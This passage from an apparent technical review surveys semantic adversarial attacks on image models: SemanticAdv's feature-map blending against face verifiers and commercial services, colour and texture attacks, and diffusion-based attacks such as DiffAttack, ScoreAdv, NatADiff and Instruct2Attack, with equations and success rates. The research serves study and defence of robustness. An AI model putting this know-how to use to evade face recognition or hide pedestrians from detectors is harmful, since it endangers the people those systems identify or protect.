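Joshi and colleagues also tried to prove that the number of settings limits the attacker. They analysed a much simpler problem, in which each input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers from one of two classes, with means $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$. Every input is its class mean plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. A linear classifier takes the dot product of the input and a weight vector $w$ of length one, and uses the sign of the result as the label.

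The attacker can move the input only along $k$ fixed directions, which stand for the attributes and form the columns of a matrix $U$. No single number may change by more than $\epsilon$. Let $\beta$ be the probability that at least one permitted change makes the classifier wrong. Then

$$\beta \le \exp\left(-\frac{\big(\langle w,\theta^*\rangle - k\,\|U\|_{\infty,1}\,\|w^\top U\|_\infty\,\epsilon\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

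provided that the expression in the inner brackets is not negative.

The first term in those brackets is the classifier's average margin, or how far a typical input lies on the correct side of the boundary. The second is a limit on how much of that margin the attacker can remove, which the proof first derives from the permitted directions. An attack can succeed only on inputs where noise has already removed the rest of the margin, and a standard result on Gaussian noise bounds how common those inputs are.

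Suppose the average margin is 5, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and each direction lets the attacker remove at most 0.5. The attacker can then succeed on at most 0.03% of inputs with two directions and at most about 14% with six. With ten directions, the limit reaches 100%, so it guarantees nothing. This example keeps the two norms of $U$ fixed, although they can change as directions are added. A similar bound for ordinary pixel noise depends on the number of pixels rather than attributes, so it becomes useless much sooner.

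The theorem limits what an attacker with few settings can do, but it doesn't prove that an attacker with many settings will succeed. It doesn't cover the attack on faces, because a translation network does more than add fixed patterns to a photograph, the gender classifier isn't linear, and the real attack sets no limit $\epsilon$ on how much each pixel can change. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't apply directly to deep networks.

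They also ran a small experiment with a two-layer network and images of 100 pixels. The network's accuracy fell as the number of directions grew, as the theorem suggests. But passing the altered image through a simple nonlinear function made the attacks weaker, a result that surprised them and that they did not explain.

### From one number to a whole feature map

In *SemanticAdv*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019) chose the harder task of making a face verifier match one person's photograph to another chosen person. The verifiers accepted a match if the distance between the two faces' descriptors was below a threshold. They edited the photographs with StarGAN, which they retrained on CelebA for images of 112 by 112 pixels. Each attack could add or remove one of 17 attributes, mostly hair colours and facial expressions.

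They compared two ways of searching between the original face and the edited one. The simpler way mixes the domain labels. If $c$ describes the original face and $c^{new}$ describes the face after the edit, the attacker looks for a single number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$x^* = G(x, c^*), \qquad c^* = \alpha\, c + (1-\alpha)\, c^{new}.$$

When the edit changes black hair to blond, the hair ranges from fully black at $\alpha = 1$ to fully blond at $\alpha = 0$.

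The second way mixes the two faces inside the network. The first part of StarGAN, the encoder, turns a photograph and a domain label into a feature map, a stack of grids whose numbers describe patterns at each position in the image. The second part, the decoder, turns the feature map into a picture. Qiu and colleagues ran the encoder twice, once with each label, and blended the results:

$$x^* = G_{dec}(f^*), \qquad f^* = \beta \odot G_{enc}(x,c) + (1-\beta)\odot G_{enc}(x,c^{new}).$$

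Here $\beta$ is a tensor, a block of weights with the same shape as the feature map, rather than a probability as before. The symbol $\odot$ means that each weight multiplies the number in the same position. Every weight lies between 0 and 1, and the attack can choose each one separately.

Suppose two numbers in the feature map are 2 and 5 for the black-haired face, and 3 and 1 for the blond one. If both share a weight of 0.5, the blend is 2.5 and 3. With separate weights, the attacker can get 3 and 5 by taking the first number from the blond face and the second from the black-haired one. No shared weight produces that pair. Each feature can move anywhere between its values for the two faces, like a pixel under an L-infinity budget, except that the edit sets the limits.

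So many separate weights could produce a patchwork. Qiu and colleagues therefore added a penalty for differences between neighbouring positions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{smooth} = \sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\sum_{w=1}^{W}\|\beta_{h+1,w}-\beta_{h,w}\|_2^2 + \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{w=1}^{W-1}\|\beta_{h,w+1}-\beta_{h,w}\|_2^2.$$

$H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the feature map. If a weight in one channel is 0.2 at one position and 0.9 at the next, the pair adds 0.49 to the penalty. Equal neighbouring weights add nothing, so the penalty favours patches with a uniform blend.

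The full loss is

$$\max\{\kappa,\; \Phi(x^*, x^{tgt})\} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{smooth},$$

where $\Phi$ is the distance between the descriptors of the altered face and the target's photograph. The first term stops falling when the distance reaches $\kappa$. A lower $\kappa$ forces the attack to bring the two faces closer together.

StarGAN doesn't reproduce a face exactly even when there is nothing to change. Qiu and colleagues therefore first adjusted the input photograph until the network's output matched the original as closely as possible, and started the attack from there.

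### 0.08% against 100%

Both searches attacked the same ResNet-101 verifier, at a threshold that accepted one in 1,000 pairs of different people as matches. Mixing the labels succeeded for 0.08% of the faces (one in 1,280), while mixing the feature maps succeeded for 100%.

On the four verifiers in the study, mixing labels succeeded between 0.08% and 0.31% of the time. Applying the edits at full strength, with no search, gave exactly the same success rate on each verifier. Searching over $\alpha$ did not improve the success rate because it could only weaken the edits.

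Joshi and colleagues often succeeded by changing a single attribute, but they only had to make a two-way classifier wrong, while Qiu and colleagues had to make a face match one particular stranger. Joshi's sliders could also go well beyond a normal edit, and $\alpha$ couldn't. An attack on a verifier might still succeed by changing many attributes at once, with wider limits on each.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that the feature map did better because it gives the attack more freedom. The choice of layer also mattered. At a stricter threshold, which let through one in 10,000 pairs, the attack succeeded 99.45% of the time when it blended just before the decoder started to enlarge the feature map, 59.53% when it blended soon after the encoder had finished shrinking the image, and 73.52% when it blended after the second enlargement. Blending after the second enlargement uses the finest grid of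 weights of the three, so it should have worked best if a finer grid were all the attack needed.

A face counts as a success in the headline figures if any of its 17 edits worked. On average, a single edit against the ResNet-101 verifier succeeded 99.3% of the time at the looser threshold and 76.6% at the stricter one. At the stricter threshold, edits to the mouth and eyebrows worked less often than edits to hair colour or skin tone.

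### Transfer to other verifiers

To test transfer, Qiu and colleagues made adversarial faces against the ResNet-101 verifier and tried them on other models, including the commercial services Face++, AliYun and Azure. They compared their method with Carlini and Wagner's pixel attack, and with a StarGAN edit followed by that attack.

| Tested on | Blended feature maps | Pixel attack | StarGAN edit, then pixel attack |
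|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 53.0% | 61.5% |
| ResNet-50, different training loss | 83.7% | 57.9% | 57.0% |
| ResNet-101, different training loss | 88.8% | 61.7% | 69.5% |
| Face++ | 67.7% | 37.2% | 47.5% |
| AliYun | 36.5% | 18.0% | 20.0% |
| Azure | 15.6% | 3.1% | 5.6% |

The combined attack is a useful control because the first and last columns would be about the same if the new method were only a StarGAN edit plus pixel noise.

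Part of the gap may come from larger changes, though, because the blended features have no size restriction, while Carlini and Wagner's attack is designed to keep its changes small. The best of the pixel attacks designed for transfer, limited to changes of 8 levels out of 255, came closer, with 56.1% on Face++, 30.0% on AliYun and 12.0% on Azure.

The high rates also depend on pushing faces past the threshold used in the test. For the three research models, the attack used the stricter threshold and the test used the looser one. For the services, the attack used an even smaller distance. When the attack and the test used the same threshold, only 10.8% to 23.6% of the faces transferred from ResNet-101 to the other research models at the looser threshold, and at most 0.5% did at the stricter one. An attacker therefore needs to push a face well past the threshold on a model they have, and even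 then may fail against a system with a strict threshold.

### Hiding a pedestrian

Qiu and colleagues tried the same method on street scenes, with an editing network that worked from a label map of the scene. They added a car to the map near a pedestrian and encoded both versions. The attack then searched for a blend of the two encodings that would make a segmentation network miss the pedestrian.

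In one example, the picture contained a new car and the original pedestrian, but the segmentation network no longer marked the pedestrian. In another, an inserted car made the network label a cyclist as a pedestrian. The paper gives no success rate for street scenes.

The feature map had 1,024 channels of 16 by 16 positions, so the attack could adjust 262,144 weights. An ordinary pixel attack on the same scene would have had fewer numbers to adjust, 196,608, because the image was 256 by 256 pixels with three colour values each. The decoder restricted the search by turning every blend into something like a street scene, and each feature had to stay between its values in the two versions.

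### Searching for colours

Bhattad and colleagues' colour attack used a network that colours black-and-white photographs. Let $X_L$ be the brightness of each pixel, $X_{ab}$ the colour hints and $M$ a mask that marks where the hints are. The network $C$ has weights $\theta$, the classifier is $F$, and $t$ is the wrong label the attacker wants. Both versions of the attack lower the same cross-entropy loss $J$, but they change different things:

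$$\min_{\theta} J\big(F(C(X_L, X_{ab}, M;\theta)),\,t\big) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_{M,\,X_{ab}} J\big(F(C(X_L, X_{ab}, M;\theta)),\,t\big).$$

The first version of the attack changes the network's weights, and it produced the blue road that a classifier labelled a tench. The unnatural colours in its images were often typical of photographs of the target class. For example, a pretzel took on a green tint when the target was "golf cart", and photographs of golf carts usually contain a lot of grass.

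The second version keeps the network fixed and searches the colour hints and the mask that sets their positions. Each pixel has two colour values and one mask value, so the search can adjust as many numbers as the finished picture contains. But the network still smooths the colours within each object, and the attack can't change the brightness, which carries most of the detail. Searching only the hints or only the mask also worked, but took longer and gave slightly worse results.

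Bhattad and colleagues divided each picture into eight groups of similar colours to decide which original colours to keep. They took their 50 hints from the four groups whose colours the network predicted with the most confidence. The attack adjusted the hints until the classifier gave the target label and its confidence had roughly stabilised.

On ImageNet photographs, with a wrong label chosen in advance, the attack succeeded 99.78% of the time against ResNet-50, 99.83% against DenseNet-121 and 100% against VGG-19. The success rate was almost the same with 25 starting hints as with 100. The average L-infinity distance was about 0.45, some 14 times the usual limit of 8/255. In a later study by Fazlija and colleagues, the recoloured images did not pass as unaltered.

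Images made against ResNet-50 fooled DenseNet-121 28.6% of the time and VGG-19 31.0% of the time. Carlini and Wagner's pixel attack fooled them 16.5% and 11.0% of the time. Taking hints from more groups kept the colours closer to the original but made the attack transfer less well.

The advantage over pixel attacks depends on which pixel attacks are used for comparison. Bhattad and colleagues compared their method with older pixel attacks that weren't designed to transfer. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023) tested a newer colour attack, Natural Color Fool, which recolours each region with colours that are realistic for it, and found that it usually transferred worse than pixel attacks designed for transfer.

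The colour attack also worked on a network that writes captions. In one example, recolouring the picture replaced "stop sign" in the caption with "cat sitting".

### Changing texture without a translation network

Bhattad and colleagues' second attack changes the pixels directly. It copies texture onto the original image from a similar picture of the target class. To measure texture, it records which internal features of VGG-19, a trained image classifier, tend to occur together. It then adjusts the original's pixels to bring these statistics closer to those of the other picture, while a second loss pushes the target model's prediction towards the wrong label.

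No generator restricts the result here, so the attack has to stop before the photograph starts to look like a painting. At the main settings, its success rate was 98.0% against ResNet-50, 99.7% against DenseNet-121 and 99.5% against VGG-19. Of the images made against ResNet-50, 24.5% also fooled DenseNet-121 and 34.8% fooled VGG-19, about as many as with the colour attack.

When Bhattad and colleagues kept the same texture setting but removed the loss term that pushes the prediction toward the wrong label, the borrowed texture alone still fooled ResNet-50 25% of the time.

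### What more freedom buys, and what it costs

An attacker who can only make hair blonder will often find that no shade of blond fools the model. Controlling thousands of features separately usually solves this, but "blond hair" then describes the change poorly. The hair may be blond, but the attack also blends other features of the original face and its ordinary blond version into a combination that neither would have. A developer told that a verifier failed on "pale skin" might collect more pictures of pale people, even though the plain pale-skin edit would almost never have fooled the verifier.

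The same conflict appears in the colour attack when it can change the network's weights. But the number of values in the search is only a rough measure of freedom. Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*, worked with an attack that changes just two numbers for each channel of a feature map, its mean $\mu$ and its standard deviation. These mostly control an image's style. If $\phi$ is the original feature map, the altered one is

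$$\tilde\phi = e^{\tau^\sigma}(\phi - \mu) + e^{\tau^\mu}\mu,$$

and a fixed decoder turns it back into a picture. The attacker searches for $\tau^\mu$ and $\tau^\sigma$, within a limit. At a limit of 3, for example, each mean and standard deviation can grow to three times its original value or shrink to a third of it.

This attack originally fooled its target ImageNet networks 54.2% of the time and another network 12.4% of the time. Liu and colleagues kept the same two numbers per channel but improved the search. They added momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, and randomly resized the image between steps. They also raised the limit slightly and adapted it to each image. The success rates rose to 95.5% and 58.3%. An attack with few settings may therefore fail as much because its search is weak as because it has too little to adjust, as the random tries with AttGAN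 had already suggested.

High success against a known model doesn't guarantee transfer either. In the same tests, a colour attack called ReColor fooled the known models 89.7% of the time but the other network only 9.1% of the time.

### What has replaced these methods

Editors such as StarGAN need attributes that have been defined and labelled in advance. *DiffAttack* (2026), a paper on face recognition, argues that this makes attacks based on such attributes or on reference pictures hard to extend to new cases. Newer attacks mostly search the latent code of a large general-purpose generator, which doesn't require naming the edits beforehand.

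For faces, many of these generators belong to the StyleGAN family. Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *StyleAT*, describe an attack called BoundStyle, which uses StyleGAN3. The attacker first finds a latent code $l$ that reproduces the photograph, then adjusts the generator's weights a little so that it reproduces this person well. After that the weights stay fixed, and the attack looks for a small change $\delta$ to the code:

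$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le r}\; \mathrm{sim}\big(F(G(l+\delta)),\; F(x_e)\big).$$

$F$ computes a face descriptor, and $x_e$ is another photograph of the same person that the recognition system has on file. Lowering the similarity between the two descriptors makes the system fail to recognise the person. The search is essentially 30 steps of PGD on the latent code, with $r$ as the budget.

Before the attack, seven recognition models matched about 99% of the photo pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection. At $r = 1$, they still matched 90% to 95%. At $r = 3$, the average fell to about 46%, and to about 37% on a second collection. But at this limit people became much worse at confirming that the edited face showed the same person, so some of the models' failures to match may not be mistakes. The test used 372 pairs of photographs, and its attacker only tried to avoid recognition,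 which is easier than the impersonation in SemanticAdv.

The search can apparently find edits that people can name, even though the attacker doesn't choose attributes such as "older" or "darker" in advance. The main directions that BoundStyle found corresponded to changes in age, pose and lighting.

Diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise in stages, are the other main replacement. Shapira and colleagues compared BoundStyle with DiffPrivate, which they consider the strongest earlier diffusion attack. At the highest limits tested, DiffPrivate reduced the seven models' accuracy more than BoundStyle did, to about 36% and 16% on the two collections. BoundStyle transferred better between models and took 8 seconds per image, compared with 79 for DiffPrivate.

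On photographs of objects, diffusion attacks now transfer better than colour attacks. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* introduced a method, also called DiffAttack, that transferred better than Natural Color Fool and the five pixel attacks in its tests. *TRAIL* (2025) compared seven earlier unrestricted attacks, including Bhattad and colleagues' colour attack, and treated this DiffAttack as the strongest. TRAIL's diffusion method improved on DiffAttack's transfer rate by at least 7.8% when the attacker used a convolutional network and 4.1% with a vision transformer.

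The larger search again gives the attack too much freedom. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) describes visual consistency and attack strength as conflicting goals and handles them in two separate stages. *SIDeR* (2026), which edits faces to protect privacy, reports that searching the whole latent code often makes the optimisation unstable and lets adversarial changes leak into the background. It therefore finds the face and applies the attack's gradient only there.

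## How do diffusion image editors carry out the same idea?

StarGAN and StyleGAN generate an image in one pass. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, which gives an attacker more places to interfere. The attacker can search for a different starting code, steer the half-finished image at every step so that it causes a mistake, or adjust how strongly an editor follows a written instruction. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026), which applies the idea to laser scans, attributes the move away from GANs to the better images that diffusion models generate.

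### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Training starts from ordinary photographs. Let $x_0$ be a photograph and $\epsilon$ random noise of the same size (not the perturbation budget, in this section). The noisy version at step $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon.$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, where hardly anything but noise remains. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ sees the noisy picture and the step number and learns to predict the noise, by minimising

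$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|_2^2\big].$$

Rearranging the first equation turns a prediction of the noise into an estimate of the clean picture:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

Suppose a pixel value is 0.8, the noise is 0.5 and $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.36. The noisy value is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.88. If the network predicts the noise perfectly, its estimate of the original pixel is 0.8, but if it predicts 0.4, the estimate is 0.93. Near the last step of adding noise, the formula divides by a number close to zero, so small errors become large. The model therefore makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time.

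The original procedure adds some fresh noise after each step. A variant called DDIM leaves it out and mixes the estimated picture with the predicted noise at the next, lower level:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t).$$

If the next $\bar\alpha$ is 0.64, the pixel in the example becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.94. The process has no randomness, so the same starting noise always produces the same picture and acts as a latent code.

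Stable Diffusion, a freely available model behind several of these attacks, also takes a written prompt $y$. It runs the steps on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder then expands into pixels. To make the result follow the prompt closely, the model predicts the noise with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t) + \omega\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,y) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t)\big].$$

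In classifier-free guidance, if the model predicts 0.3 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, a weight $\omega$ of 3 gives $0.3 + 3 \times (0.5 - 0.3) = 0.9$.

### Starting from an existing photograph

The simplest way to edit a photograph with a diffusion model is to add noise up to some middle step and let the model denoise it from there, as SDEdit does. Early denoising steps determine the layout and later ones the details, so a moderate amount of noise preserves the layout. But the noise is random, and the original details are lost.

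DDIM inversion avoids this by running the deterministic steps backwards:

$$x_{t+1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\,\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t).$$

An exact reversal would need the noise prediction for $x_{t+1}$, but $x_{t+1}$ is not known until the step is complete. Inversion uses the prediction for $x_t$ instead, on the assumption that the two predictions are nearly equal. Denoising the resulting code produces an image very close to the original photograph, and changing the code before denoising produces an edited version.

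*DIA* (2025) exploits this dependence by adding a small perturbation to a photograph to disrupt the inversion. *SPIN* (2026) also tries to protect photographs from diffusion editing. Both methods target the editor, whereas the attacks below use it as a tool.

### Searching the inverted code

*Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* describes DiffAttack, which works as follows:

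1. Divide the denoising process into 20 steps and invert the photograph through only the last five, to get a code $x_t$.
2. Denoise the code into a picture $x'$, using the name of the correct class as the prompt.
3. Run the picture through a classifier whose weights the attacker has, and compute the loss below.
4. Adjust the code to lower the loss, and go back to step 2, for 30 rounds.

The loss has three parts:

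$$\min_{x_t}\; -10\,J(x',y) \;+\; 10{,}000\,\mathrm{Var}(C) \;+\; 100\,\|S - S_{fix}\|_2^2.$$

$J$ is the classifier's cross-entropy for the correct label, so the first part pushes the picture towards a wrong answer. $C$ is a cross-attention map from the diffusion model, which records how strongly each position in the picture responds to a word in the prompt. For the word "dog", the map is normally bright on the dog and dark elsewhere. Lowering its variance flattens it, so the diffusion model no longer locates the dog either. The hope is that a picture that misleads both networks will mislead others too.

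$S$ contains self-attention maps, which record how positions in the picture relate to each other and so reflect its layout. The third part keeps these maps close to $S_{fix}$, the maps of an untouched copy.

Flattening the attention map helped only slightly. When the attack used Inception-v3, the average accuracy of the other models was 66.5% without that part of the loss and 65.4% with it. The number of inverted steps had a much larger effect on how the pictures looked. The Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) fell from 97.9 with ten steps and no other safeguards to 66.7 with five. The full method reduced it to 62.3, compared with 57.8 for the unaltered photographs.

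On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, DiffAttack reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 92.7% to 3.7%. The same pictures reduced the average accuracy of ten other models from 89.4% to 39.2%. The best pixel attack reduced it to 40.9%, but with a worse distance of 79.8. DiffAttack's advantage depended on which model it attacked first. When the attacks started from Inception-v3, the pixel attack PI-FGSM did better, reducing the other models' accuracy to 58.4%, compared with 65.4% for DiffAttack. DiffAttack was more effective when it attacked two known models, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, together and without the attention loss. It then reduced the other models' accuracy to 27.1%, compared with 38.0% for a pixel attack on the same pair.

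Making a model assign a particular wrong label, chosen in advance, was far harder. VGG-19 assigned the chosen label to 61.4% of the pictures made against it, and other models did so 0.1% of the time. Taking steps ten times as large raised these rates to 99.8% and 3.7%, but it also raised the Fréchet distance to 147.

One experiment changed the internal representation of the prompt and left the picture's code unchanged. This fooled Inception-v3 as often as the normal attack did, but ResNet-50 still labelled 79.6% of the pictures correctly, compared with 59.5% under the normal attack. The paper's explanation is that text changes a picture at a high level and gives little control over local areas. Qiu and colleagues had seen a similar gap between mixing labels and mixing feature maps in StarGAN.

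*Content-Based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) also maps a photograph to a code in Stable Diffusion and searches from there, but with more freedom to change shapes, textures and colours. Its method, ACA, beat earlier attacks by an average of 13.3% to 50.4% on ordinary models and 16.8% to 48.0% on defended ones. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks via Diffusion Models* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) fine-tunes the code or the diffusion model itself, or uses a mask to bring in another image's code. It reached a success rate of about 100% in several settings. *SCA* (2024) uses a different inversion method to keep the image's meaning closer to the original. According to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), researchers have also used inversion to attack face recognition, with makeup transfer and with inpainting that preserves a person's identity.

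### Pushing the picture at every step

DiffAttack has to finish a picture before it can learn anything from the classifier. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *AdvDiffuser*, let the classifier intervene throughout. Each of their steps begins with the diffusion model removing some noise. PGD then changes the result to raise the classifier's loss, within a small L2 limit, and stops as soon as the classifier is wrong. If the attacker wants to edit a photograph, the method finally blends part of the original back in:

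$$x_{t-1} = m \odot x^{orig}_{t-1} + (1-m)\odot \mathrm{PGD}(\tilde x_{t-1}).$$

Here $\tilde x_{t-1}$ is the picture after denoising and $x^{orig}_{t-1}$ is the photograph with the amount of noise for step $t-1$ added. The mask $m$ is close to 1 in the regions that the classifier relies on to recognise the correct class, usually the main object, so most of the change is outside those regions. Without a photograph, $m$ is 0 everywhere and the method generates a new picture.

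Each use of PGD can make only a change of limited size, but the total change has no limit. The next denoising step then removes whatever looks like noise. For ImageNet, the method takes 400 steps with up to 25 rounds of PGD in each, so one picture may need up to 10,000 gradient computations.

Chen and colleagues attacked three ImageNet models with adversarial training, in the white-box setting. The models had kept 29% to 38% accuracy against L-infinity perturbations of 4/255. AdvDiffuser left them with 0.2% to 0.6%. The attack that had won the 2021 ImageNet contest left 1.0% to 5.6%, with LPIPS distances at least four times as large. On CIFAR-10, three of the most robust models of the time kept about 10% to 12%. (The paper heads these last figures "attack success rates", but they make sense only as remaining accuracy.)

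Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, replaced PGD with a single push. If $\bar x_{t-1}$ is the picture after ordinary denoising and $p_f(y_{tar}\mid\cdot)$ is the target model's probability for the wrong label, the new picture is

$$\tilde x_{t-1} = \bar x_{t-1} + s\,\sigma_t^2\,\nabla \log p_f(y_{tar}\mid \bar x_{t-1}).$$

The factor $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the random noise at that step, so the pushes shrink as the picture becomes clearer. Once a picture is finished, the method uses the classifier's gradient to improve the starting noise, then runs again, three times in all. Like AdvDiffuser, it can blend in a photograph or work without one.

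In Huang and Tang's tests, pictures that ScoreAdv made against ResNet-50 fooled it 97.6% of the time and nine other models 51.2% of the time on average. DiffAttack and AdvDiffuser both averaged 45.6%, and PGD averaged 23.8%. Of the pictures ScoreAdv made against Inception-v3, 57.6% fooled an adversarially trained version of that model, compared with 44.8% for DiffAttack. Cleaning the pictures with another diffusion model lowered ScoreAdv's success rate by 18.7 percentage points and PGD's by 51.2.

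Huang and Tang describe these attacks as targeted, but their transfer rates probably count any wrong label as a success. They report a 20.8% transfer rate for PGD examples made using VGG-19, whereas in DiffAttack's tests, no pixel attack made using VGG-19 caused other models to output the chosen label more than 0.6% of the time.

### When the classifier's gradient adds only noise

*AdvDiff* (2023) showed how to add a classifier's gradient to any pretrained diffusion model that accepts a class label. The method generates new pictures without starting from a photograph. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) identified a weakness in this approach: a picture made with the gradient often looks almost the same as the one the model would have made without it. The diffusion model keeps the picture realistic while the classifier pulls it towards the nearest misclassification, which is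 usually an imperceptible pattern. The result then amounts to a small perturbation of a generated picture.

Collins and colleagues wanted visible features of the wrong class. They first estimate the clean picture, because ordinary classifiers have never seen noisy ones, and average the classifier's logits over several transformed copies, which weakens fragile pixel patterns. They also add a second prompt that names both classes, such as "banana and burger" for a burger that the classifier should label "banana". The noise prediction becomes

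$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t) + (1-\mu)\,\omega\,v_{burger} + \mu\,\rho\,v_{both} - s\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;g.$$

Each $v$ is the difference that a prompt makes to the predicted noise, and $g$ is the classifier's gradient, scaled to length one. The weights $\omega$, $\rho$ and $s$ set the strength of the three influences. The experiments use $\mu = 0.2$, which keeps 80% of the model's usual pull towards a burger and adds some pull towards a picture with both.

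The table shows how often images made to fool ResNet-50 were given any wrong label. The eight other models include the two with adversarial training. In the last two rows, the attacker targeted the class whose name was closest in meaning to the true one.

| Attack | Starts from a photograph | ResNet-50 | Eight others, average | Adversarially trained ResNet, Inception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Yes | 99% | 7% | 5%, 8% |
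| DiffAttack | Yes | 93% | 42% | 35%, 43% |
| ACA | Yes | 79% | 50% | 50%, 53% |
| Gradient alone, as in AdvDiff | No | 100% | 39% | 39%, 41% |
| NatADiff | No | 99% | 64% | 65%, 67% |

The transfer rates in the last two rows may be inflated. The models mislabelled about 6% of ordinary photographs, but the comparison doesn't give their error rate on pictures that Stable Diffusion makes without any attack. With random wrong labels, the gradient alone had an average transfer rate of 31% to 35%, whichever of three classifiers supplied it. That is high for a nearly invisible change, since the rate for PGD was about 7%, and much of it could be ordinary error on generated pictures.

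NatADiff's second prompt creates another difficulty, because a picture of a banana and a burger may simply contain a banana, which makes "banana" a reasonable answer. Image quality also suffered when the wrong class was chosen at random. Against the large transformer ViT-H, such attacks left visible artefacts, which Collins and colleagues say inflated the success rate.

Whether NatADiff or ScoreAdv, both from 2025, transfers better between classifiers depends on whose test one uses. In the ScoreAdv paper, Huang and Tang ran both methods against ResNet-50 and found that 18.7% of NatADiff's images also fooled Inception-v3, compared with 46.7% of ScoreAdv's. In the NatADiff paper, Collins and colleagues report higher rates for their method, 60.1% with random wrong labels and 68.3% with similar wrong labels.

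### Following a written instruction

*InstructPix2Pix* (2022) introduced an editor that lets the user request a particular edit, which none of the attacks described so far allows. The editor was made by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on images paired with written editing instructions. It takes a photograph $x$ and an instruction $L$, such as "make it snow". The weight $s_I$ controls how closely the result resembles the photograph, and $s_T$ controls how closely it follows the instruction.

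Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Instruct2Attack*, built their attack on an editor of this kind. They left its weights fixed and multiplied the two influences by blocks of numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

$$\tilde e = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s_I\,\alpha\odot\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,x) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\big] + s_T\,\beta\odot\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,x,L) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,x)\big].$$

$z_t$ is the compressed picture at step $t$. The first bracket is the change the photograph makes to the predicted noise, and the second is the further change the instruction makes. The numbers in $\alpha$ and $\beta$ lie between 0 and 1, and setting them all to 1 gives an ordinary edit. Setting $\beta$ to 0 at a position removes the instruction's contribution there, and setting $\alpha$ to 0 removes the photograph's.

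The attack starts from random noise, runs the editor, and looks for values that fool the classifier without changing the picture too much:

$$\max_{\alpha,\beta}\; L(\theta, x_{adv}, y) \quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,x_{adv}) \le \tau.$$

As before, $L$ is the classifier's loss; $d$ is a perceptual distance, and $\tau$ is the limit on that distance. The attack resembles SemanticAdv's blending of feature maps, but it uses a sentence instead of StarGAN's fixed list of attributes. Stable Diffusion compresses a picture of 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 positions with four channels, so $\alpha$ and $\beta$ together would contain 32,768 numbers.

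Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write an editing instruction for each photograph. The edits changed, for example, the weather, the background, the lighting, the colour or shape of an object, or the style of the whole image. A Swin-L transformer, then the strongest ImageNet model on the RobustBench leaderboard, had a robust accuracy of 59.56%, which fell to 4.98% under Instruct2Attack. Part of that drop may come from the edits themselves, since a photograph turned into a snowy scene or a painting could be harder to classify even without a search. An instruction can also change the true label, which can't be detected from the classifier's accuracy.

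Later work uses language in other ways. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) generates adversarial images from a description instead of a photograph, and extends this to 3D objects. One description fits many different pictures, which makes the search unstable, so the method roughly predicts where the denoising is heading and uses that prediction to steady the attack. In *DarkLLM* (2026), the instruction describes the attacker's goal, such as making a vision-language model (which takes both pictures and text) produce a chosen false caption, or making a segmentation model mark nothing. The method adds a pixel perturbation to the photograph and does not edit the scene. Flux-Guard, the text-guided face editor, is closer to Instruct2Attack.

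### Compared with GAN translation

Only some of these methods are translation, because the others never receive a picture to translate.

| Method | Starts from | What the attack adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack, ACA | A photograph | The inverted code |
| Instruct2Attack | A photograph and an instruction | The local strength of each |
| AdvDiffuser, ScoreAdv | A photograph or nothing | The picture at every step |
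| AdvDiff, NatADiff | A class name | The picture at every step |

DiffAttack edits photographs but doesn't let the attacker choose which property to change. Instruct2Attack is the closest to StarGAN in this respect, and it allows many more kinds of edit. Liu and colleagues point out that GANs separate attributes well in structured images such as faces and street views, but much less well in complex photographs of other subjects.

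The diffusion attacks also need little or no training, because an attacker can download a general model. But they are far slower than a trained generator. In DiffAttack's tests, one trained generator made an adversarial image in 0.01 seconds with 0.24 gigabytes of memory, while DiffAttack needed 29.9 seconds and 14 gigabytes. DiffAttack would therefore take more than eight hours to process 1,000 photographs. NatADiff needs about 103 seconds per picture on a newer graphics card.

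DiffAttack transferred better than all the trained GAN generators in the same tests, but those generators could change each pixel by at most 10 levels. The tests therefore compare DiffAttack with norm-bounded attacks like AdvGAN, and we can learn little from them about translation by StarGAN.

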